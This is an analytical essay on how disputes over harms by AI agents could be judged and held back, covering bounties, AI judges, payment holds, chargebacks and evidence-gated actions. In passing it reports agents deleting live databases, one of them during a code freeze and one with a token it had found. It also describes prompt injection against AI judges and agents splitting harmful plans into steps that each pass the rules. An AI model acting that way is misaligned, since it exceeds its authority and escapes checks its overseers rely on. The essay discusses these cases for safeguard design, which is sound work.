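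A government can also act for people who don't know they are victims. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks by its agents, including the one on Hugging Face. The state accuses the company of endangering the public by testing powerful models without adequate safeguards. But governments have limited staff and are unlikely to sue over scattered small losses.

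Bounties would pay anyone who found a wrongful action, much as the 1812 Act gave informers half the fine when a privateer's captain failed to keep a journal. With AI, searching for violations would cost very little, and a customer's own agent could check every bill for a missing $2. But filing bad complaints would cost just as little. Google Search received more than five billion requests to remove pirated material in 2025, up from 250,000 a year fifteen years earlier, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. Many of the requests were for pages Google had never listed.

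A deposit would discourage some bad complaints. If a successful complaint earns $100 and a failed one costs a $20 deposit, a bounty hunter can expect to make money on any complaint with more than a one in six chance of success, so an adjudicator could receive up to five bad complaints for each good one. With a $100 deposit, the hunter needs better than an even chance. A deposit that large would deter many real victims, so the rules could allow them a few complaints a year without one. The rules would also have to deny payment to hunters who provoked the violation, for example by hiding instructions for the agent in a web page.

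### Who appoints and pays the judge

On YouTube, the copyright owner who made a claim is the first to decide a dispute over it. The uploader can appeal, but only to the same owner, who has seven days to respond. Uploaders who appealed in 2025 won 75 per cent of the time. Either the owners had rejected many good disputes the first time, or they lost interest when keeping the money required a formal legal demand.

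The European dispute bodies are more independent because users choose which body hears the case, although companies pay the fees. This reverses the problem of the colonial prize judges, who lived on fees from captors, since a European body that often rules for users may attract more of them and earn more. User Rights found against the company in 84.4 per cent of the cases it concluded. This could reflect that incentive, but it could also mean that companies decide badly or that users bring only strong cases.

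A judge's background can also raise doubts. Hughes was the founding director of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions, and many of Appeals Centre Europe's cases are against Meta. The centre's results don't suggest that it favours Meta. When it reviewed removed posts, it overturned 55 per cent of Facebook's decisions and 47 per cent of Instagram's, both owned by Meta, compared with 49 per cent of TikTok's.

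A safer arrangement for AI agents would have a regulator appoint the adjudicators, assign them cases at random and pay their salaries from a levy on deployers. The levy could be based on how much a company's agents do, so that the company pays the same whoever wins. A hundredth of a cent on each of Salesforce's 7.2 billion tasks would raise $720,000 a quarter, enough for 144,000 rulings at $5 each. That would cover a large random sample of actions and many complaints.

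### When an AI judges an AI

Unlike a simple rule-checker, a language model can read a conversation, and it costs far less than a person. But if the agent runs on the same model, that model may well pass the agent's mistakes as reasonable. The models that voted on the office-work test missed four of the five violations that people found in a sample.

A second AI judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a session counts as wrongful only when both judges flag it, and their mistakes are unrelated, false flags in a million sessions fall from 67,000 to about 4,500, but violations caught also fall, from 636 to 404. Judges built by different companies would probably share some mistakes, because developers train their models on much of the same text, so both numbers would fall by less.

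An AI judge can also be attacked through the record it reads, because the agent, its deployer or an attacker wrote some of the text and could have included instructions to the judge. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which combined attacks on AI agents succeeded 84 per cent of the time. Newer models may resist better, but a judge that decides who gets paid would attract determined attackers. It should be able only to return a decision, and it should treat everything in the record as evidence.

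The losing side therefore needs a way to appeal, first perhaps to a different model and then to a person. If deployers appealed 9.9 per cent of the false flags in the million-session example, people would hear about 6,600 cases, at a cost of around $33,000. Deployers would probably appeal far more often, because a company can have software write its appeals. A customer who wrongly lost a $2 claim would probably do nothing, so over time appeals would correct the mistakes that hurt companies but not those that hurt customers.

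To correct this imbalance, people could also review a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed. Reviewing about 3,000 would cost $15,000 and give a 95 per cent chance of catching a kind of error that occurs once in 1,000 decisions. When a reviewer finds such an error, the ruling should apply to every case with the same facts, including those of people who never complained. This is much easier than it was for a prize court, because software can search all past decisions for matching facts.

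### Laws written as programs

Some proposals from 2026 would build legal judgment into the systems that agents use. Blycha and colleagues propose registering each AI system to an identifiable person or company and attaching legal instruments to it. Software would evaluate these instruments whenever the agent acts. An instrument could contain the deployer's instructions and the statutes and court decisions that apply to that kind of action. The responsible person could also withdraw the agent's authority.

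This would work well for a rule like a $100 spending limit, which can be checked with arithmetic. But much of the law uses terms like "reasonable care", and applying them takes a judgment about meaning. The proposal allows for such judgments, but they would bring back the errors of AI judges, and those errors would happen as fast as the agents act. Someone must also translate each law into a program and update it after every relevant court decision, and a mistake would affect every agent that relied on the program. Blycha and colleagues list drafting and people outside the framework among its limits, and leave testing for later. The checks would not cover unregistered agents.

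Ruan sees a problem in the fact that many AI agents plan their work, carry it out and then judge it themselves. He proposes giving these jobs to separate parts of a system, as a constitution separates lawmakers, officials and courts. An independent checker would examine an agent's work before the work was released or had any irreversible effect, and would send disputes to a "Judicial DAO", a court run as an online organisation under rules written in software.

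The separation is sensible, but the court might not be very independent. The system would run on a network that Ruan's own foundation promotes, with a digital token that participants would stake and could forfeit. If the judges also held the token, they would profit when more companies used the network, so they might hesitate to rule against a large customer. Ruan admits that he has not settled when participants should accept such a court's rulings as legitimate. He illustrates the design with an imagined international payment, which is little evidence of how it would handle millions of real ones.

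## Holding back an action's effects until it is judged

A prize court could deliberate for weeks because the captured ship stayed in port while the judge read its papers. Until he ruled, the captors could not safely sell the ship, and the ban on breaking bulk barred them from touching its cargo. Their whole profit depended on his decision, and that dependence probably restrained them more than the bond did.

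Suppose a privateer's crew seized a neutral ship worth $10,000. If they could sell it at once, and the owner had a one in ten chance of finding them and winning in court, only a penalty of at least $100,000 would deter them. Now suppose they couldn't sell the ship until a court had ruled on it, and that the court examined every capture and wrongly awarded one innocent ship in ten to its captors. The capture would then bring them only $1,000 on average. If lawyers, port charges and the loss of the sailors in the prize crew cost them more than that, they could expect to end up worse off even without a penalty.

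Delay also hurt innocent owners, whose ships earned nothing in port, and captors could avoid the delay by taking a ransom or plundering a ship at sea. AI agents pose two further difficulties. The deployer seldom profits from what its agent wrongly takes, and many of an agent's actions take effect before anyone could hold them back.

### Making a deployer wait for its money

A payment company could still hold back the deployer's fee. Suppose Meta's planned fee for a sale that Muse helps to complete is $6 on a $200 purchase, and Meta receives it only if the customer does not complain within two months. If one purchase in a hundred goes wrong and costs the customer the full $200, the average loss per purchase is $2 for customers but only 6 cents for Meta. Meta would therefore lose money by spending 10 cents a purchase on a safeguard that prevented all these mistakes.

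When a company replaces a clerk with an AI agent, there is even less to hold back. The company saves the clerk's wages, and no outsider holds that money. A regulator could make the company deposit an equal sum, but that deposit would be a bond.

Holding money back works better when the agent collects payments for its deployer. Card processors already keep part of a risky merchant's takings for some months to cover refunds. Suppose an agent brings in $10,000 a day, including $2,000 from wrongful charges of $2 each, and the first ruling comes after fifty days. By then the deployer has wrongly charged customers $100,000. If the processor holds all takings for sixty days, it still has the money to repay every customer.

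The hold would be expensive for an honest deployer, which would always have $600,000 held back. If it could earn 12 per cent a year on that money, it would lose $72,000 a year, about 2 per cent of its revenue. Holding back a tenth of the takings would cost a tenth as much, but on day fifty the processor would have only $50,000 to repay the $100,000.

### What can be held or undone

The right check depends on what happens if a ruling comes too late:

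| Effect | Example | What delay can do | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment | An agent buys a $300 chair against a $100 limit | The bank can reverse the payment for weeks | A spending limit, then a chargeback |
| Payment that nobody can reverse | An agent pays an unknown seller in cryptocurrency | A hold helps only before the money goes | Escrow or the user's confirmation |
| Change to data | An agent deletes a database | The provider can keep a copy | Delayed deletion, with a bond for any remaining loss |
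| Disclosure | An agent gives a stranger someone's address | Nothing, once the stranger has read it | Permission from the person concerned |
| Public statement | An agent publishes an attack on a volunteer | Removal stops only new readers | Human review before publication |
| Physical effect | An agent prescribes the wrong drug | Nothing, once the patient has taken it | Independent evidence beforehand |

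Deletion is easy to delay because a provider can hide the data immediately and destroy it later. If Railway had kept PocketOS's deleted volume for a week and had not let the agent shorten that period with its token, PocketOS could have recovered its current data without waiting for Railway's off-site backups. A delay enforced by the system is much more reliable than an instruction telling the agent to wait. Bindschaedler and colleagues mention an agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything.

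Restoring a copy does not undo everything that happened while the data was missing. A driver who found no record of his booking may already have rented another car. Keeping deleted data is also bad for people who wanted it gone, so a provider should keep it only briefly and restrict who can open it.

For disclosures and public statements, a later ruling can usually award only money. The threat of damages still gives a solvent deployer a reason to take care, but a deployer without assets can ignore it, and victims may struggle to put a price on a leaked address. Recourse excludes such harms for these reasons. A simple check would often be enough to prevent them. Muse could have asked Matt Robb before sending his address, or kept the message in an outbox for ten minutes and told him it was there.

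### Reversing a card payment

In a card payment, unlike in a prize case, the merchant gets the money before any dispute is judged, and the customer can recover it through a chargeback. For credit cards, US Regulation Z gives the customer 60 days from the first statement showing a billing error to complain. The issuer then has two billing cycles, and at most 90 days, to resolve the complaint, according to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026). The customer can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime.

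Regulation E, which covers debit cards and other electronic transfers, limits how much a customer can lose when a thief uses a stolen card (Benton, 2025, *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*). The limit is $50 if the customer tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and generally $500 if he takes longer. If he still has not told the bank 60 days after it sent a statement showing the theft, he can be liable for everything the thief takes from then until he reports it.

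The rule is much harsher when the customer gave someone the card and that person overspent. The regulator's official commentary (CFPB, *§ 1005.2 Definitions*) makes the customer "fully liable" until he tells the bank that the person, such as a family member or co-worker, may no longer make payments. So if a thief uses the card to buy a $300 chair, a customer who reports the theft promptly owes at most $50, but if the customer lent the card to his brother for a $100 purchase and the brother bought the chair, the customer owes all $300.

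Lawyers have not settled whether an AI agent should be treated like the brother. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an agent is neither. The law firm Goodwin, in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), considers it largely settled that the customer must pay, but the Consumer Bankers Association, a bank trade group, says it is uncertain how Regulation E's protections apply.

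The customer would probably lose on either view. If the agent is only a tool, he made the payment himself. If the company behind the agent made it, he had given that company access. If he kept the chair, the bank could also argue that the payment benefited him, which would exclude it from the definition of an unauthorised transfer. He would have a better case if a criminal had hijacked the agent, because he never gave the criminal any authority.

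A customer who paid by credit card can also dispute the charge under Regulation Z if he did not accept the goods or the shop did not deliver them as agreed. Goodwin points out that the merchant usually bears the loss, and that some customers will use this rule to escape purchases they regret. A shop could therefore deliver exactly the chair the agent ordered and still lose the money, while the agent's provider loses nothing. Large shops can write contracts that make the provider pay, but small shops seldom have the bargaining power.

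### Banks and card networks shift the risk

Chargeflow reports that Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 make the cardholder responsible for anything an agent's provider does. The rules also require the provider to follow the cardholder's criteria and keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days, and Visa can disqualify a provider. They do not create a new way to dispute an agent's purchase. Chargeflow sells software that helps merchants fight chargebacks, and those merchants benefit when cardholders bear the loss.

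PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reports a similar change at one of the largest American banks. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* tells customers that requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The bank also reserves the right to block such tools.

A bank cannot settle the matter by contract, however. Benton notes that an agreement cannot make a customer pay more for an unauthorised transfer than Regulation E allows. Regulation E's limits would therefore apply if a court decided that an overspending agent had made an unauthorised transfer.

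At a banking conference in November, an enforcement lawyer from New York took the opposite view from Visa and Wells Fargo, arguing that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). This would put the loss on the company best able to correct the software. It would also require better evidence, because a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised.

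Some payment systems prevent disputes by enforcing the spending limit in advance. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* describes a token from Stripe and OpenAI that works only at one shop and for one basket's total. If approving a $100 basket produced such a token, the agent could not use it to buy a $300 chair, and nobody would need a chargeback.

All these protections depend on how the agent pays. Coinbase's x402 system lets an agent pay a website instantly in stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar, but it has no chargebacks. Some companies that issue stablecoins can freeze them, but FBT Gibbons says most do so only at the request of a court or the authorities. A deployer could therefore remove the customer's chance of a refund by choosing an irreversible payment method. A sensible rule would require the deployer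 to use a reversible method for purchases from unfamiliar sellers, or to put the money in escrow until the goods arrive.

### Paying for a hold that proves wrong

Holding back a lawful action also does harm. Courts have long dealt with this problem when plaintiffs ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops a defendant's conduct before trial. In March 2026 Amazon won one against the AI company Perplexity, whose shopping agent had been logging in to Amazon accounts at their owners' request. The court held that the users' permission was not enough without Amazon's, according to CPI's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). By June the case was on appeal.

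Rule 65(c) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure generally requires whoever asks for a preliminary injunction or temporary restraining order to post security to cover the other side's losses if the order proves wrongful. The judge sets the amount, and the federal government is exempt. In *W.R. Grace & Co. v. Local Union 759* (1983), the Supreme Court said that a party harmed by a mistaken injunction has no claim for damages without a bond. Courts also generally treat the bond as the most that party can recover.

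Suppose an injunction stops a company's agent for ten months and costs the company $200,000 a month in lost profit. If an appeal court then finds the order wrong and the security was $500,000, the company recovers at most a quarter of its $2 million loss. A rival with a weak case could still find it worthwhile to seek an injunction on those terms. Under prize law, by contrast, captors who detained a ship without probable cause could owe its owner damages well beyond their bond.

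But most people harmed by an agent could not afford to post full security for an injunction. One compromise would let a victim freeze a disputed payment for two days with a small deposit, and require more security to extend the freeze. An adjudicator could waive the deposit for a victim with strong evidence and little money. The deployer would then bear some of the cost of mistaken freezes, so the adjudicator would need to rule quickly.

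### Requiring evidence before the action

An adjudicator can also set conditions before the agent acts. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) proposes leaving an agent free to plan but removing its power to carry out certain high-risk actions. The paper compares the agent to a doctor, who can decide on a treatment but needs a valid licence and a patient record to prescribe a controlled drug.

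The agent tells a central program, called a hub, what it wants to do. The hub gives the request a unique number and lists the evidence it needs. The agent collects each piece from a separate source, which signs it together with the request number and an expiry time. The agent can't forge the signatures or reuse evidence from another request. The hub checks everything against a rule written in advance and refuses the action unless the rule allows it. If the rule allows it, the hub carries out the action itself or gives the agent permission for that action alone. The hub records the decision in a log that outsiders can check.

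In one example, before an agent can release new software to customers, the testing system has to confirm that the software passed its tests and that the tests covered at least 80 per cent of the code. The review system has to show two approvals and no unresolved comments, and a security scanner has to report no serious weaknesses. In another, a medical agent needs separate confirmation of the patient's record, the safety of combining the drugs and the prescriber's licence.

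PocketOS could have used a similar rule for deleting a live database, requiring the backup company to confirm that it had a recent copy and a manager to approve the deletion. But the rule would have worked only if Railway had refused any deletion that did not come through the hub. Otherwise the agent could have used the token it had found to bypass the hub. A company that adopts this design therefore has to remove every other route to the dangerous action.

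Genuine evidence can also mislead. The hub can verify that a source signed a statement but not that the statement is correct, and a licence can lapse between the check and the action. A short expiry time reduces the risk of relying on a lapsed licence, but it makes the agent collect evidence more often. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that an agent could divide a harmful plan into steps that each satisfy the rules.

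Salfeld-Nebgen has built a prototype but gives no timings, and accepts that the delay would be out of proportion for routine work. The delay and cost depend largely on whether the sources are programs or people. Three databases might respond within seconds. But if two people had to approve each release, an agent that releases software twenty times a day would need forty approvals. At five minutes each and $60 an hour, these would cost $200 a day, and every release would have to wait until two reviewers were free.

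### Which actions should wait

People use agents largely because they don't want to wait or decide. Goodwin observes that making users review a shop's terms before each purchase would reduce the risk but also make the product less attractive. If every action needed evidence or approval, an agent would save its user little more than the work of filling in a form.

The usual reply is that only a few actions need to wait. Let q be the chance that an action is wrongful, H the harm that a check beforehand would prevent but a later remedy could not repair, D the cost of delaying a lawful action, and c the cost of the check. If the check always gives the right answer, it is worth making when

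q × H > (1 − q) × D + c

Suppose an agent is about to send an irreversible payment of $50,000 to a new supplier, and one such payment in 1,000 is wrong. Checking first saves $50 on average, so it is worthwhile if the check costs $5 and the delay costs $10. If a $200 card purchase turns out to be wrong, a chargeback might recover all but $20. With a one in 100 chance of error, checking that purchase first would save only 20 cents on average, which is less than the check costs.

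On these terms, holding back dangerous actions looks affordable even for a very large deployer. If one in 100 of Salesforce's 7.2 billion quarterly tasks changed something in the outside world, and one in 100 of those needed a $5 human check, the company would pay $3.6 million a quarter for 720,000 checks. That is less than 0.4 per cent of the roughly $1 billion its agent platform and data product bring in.

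The true share could be much larger, and it depends on the agent's job. Almost everything an email agent does is a disclosure or a statement that nobody can fully take back. Its deployer would have to sort messages by how much harm they could do, for example by letting the agent confirm appointments freely but holding any message that sends personal details to a stranger. A program that sorts messages this way will sometimes misjudge them.

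Waiting can also be more dangerous than acting. If an agent that guards a hospital's network has to wait an hour before disconnecting an infected computer, the attacker may reach the patient records. The hospital could let the agent disconnect the computer immediately, because staff can reconnect it, but require approval before it erases anything.

According to Chargeflow, the European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, would let consumers choose whether a shopping agent must ask them to confirm every contract, only some (based on criteria such as a maximum price), or none. If the agent's provider was paid to recommend a contract, the agent would have to disclose the payment and ask for confirmation whatever the consumer had chosen. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must still agree to the proposal.

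Letting users switch off confirmations suits purchases, where the customer mostly risks his own money. It would protect strangers poorly, because a user can't consent for the person whose address the agent gives away. A deployer also has a reason to classify its agent's actions as routine. A regulator or insurer could instead decide which actions must wait, and apply any money limit to the day's total so that an agent couldn't avoid a $10,000 threshold by sending a hundred payments of $100.
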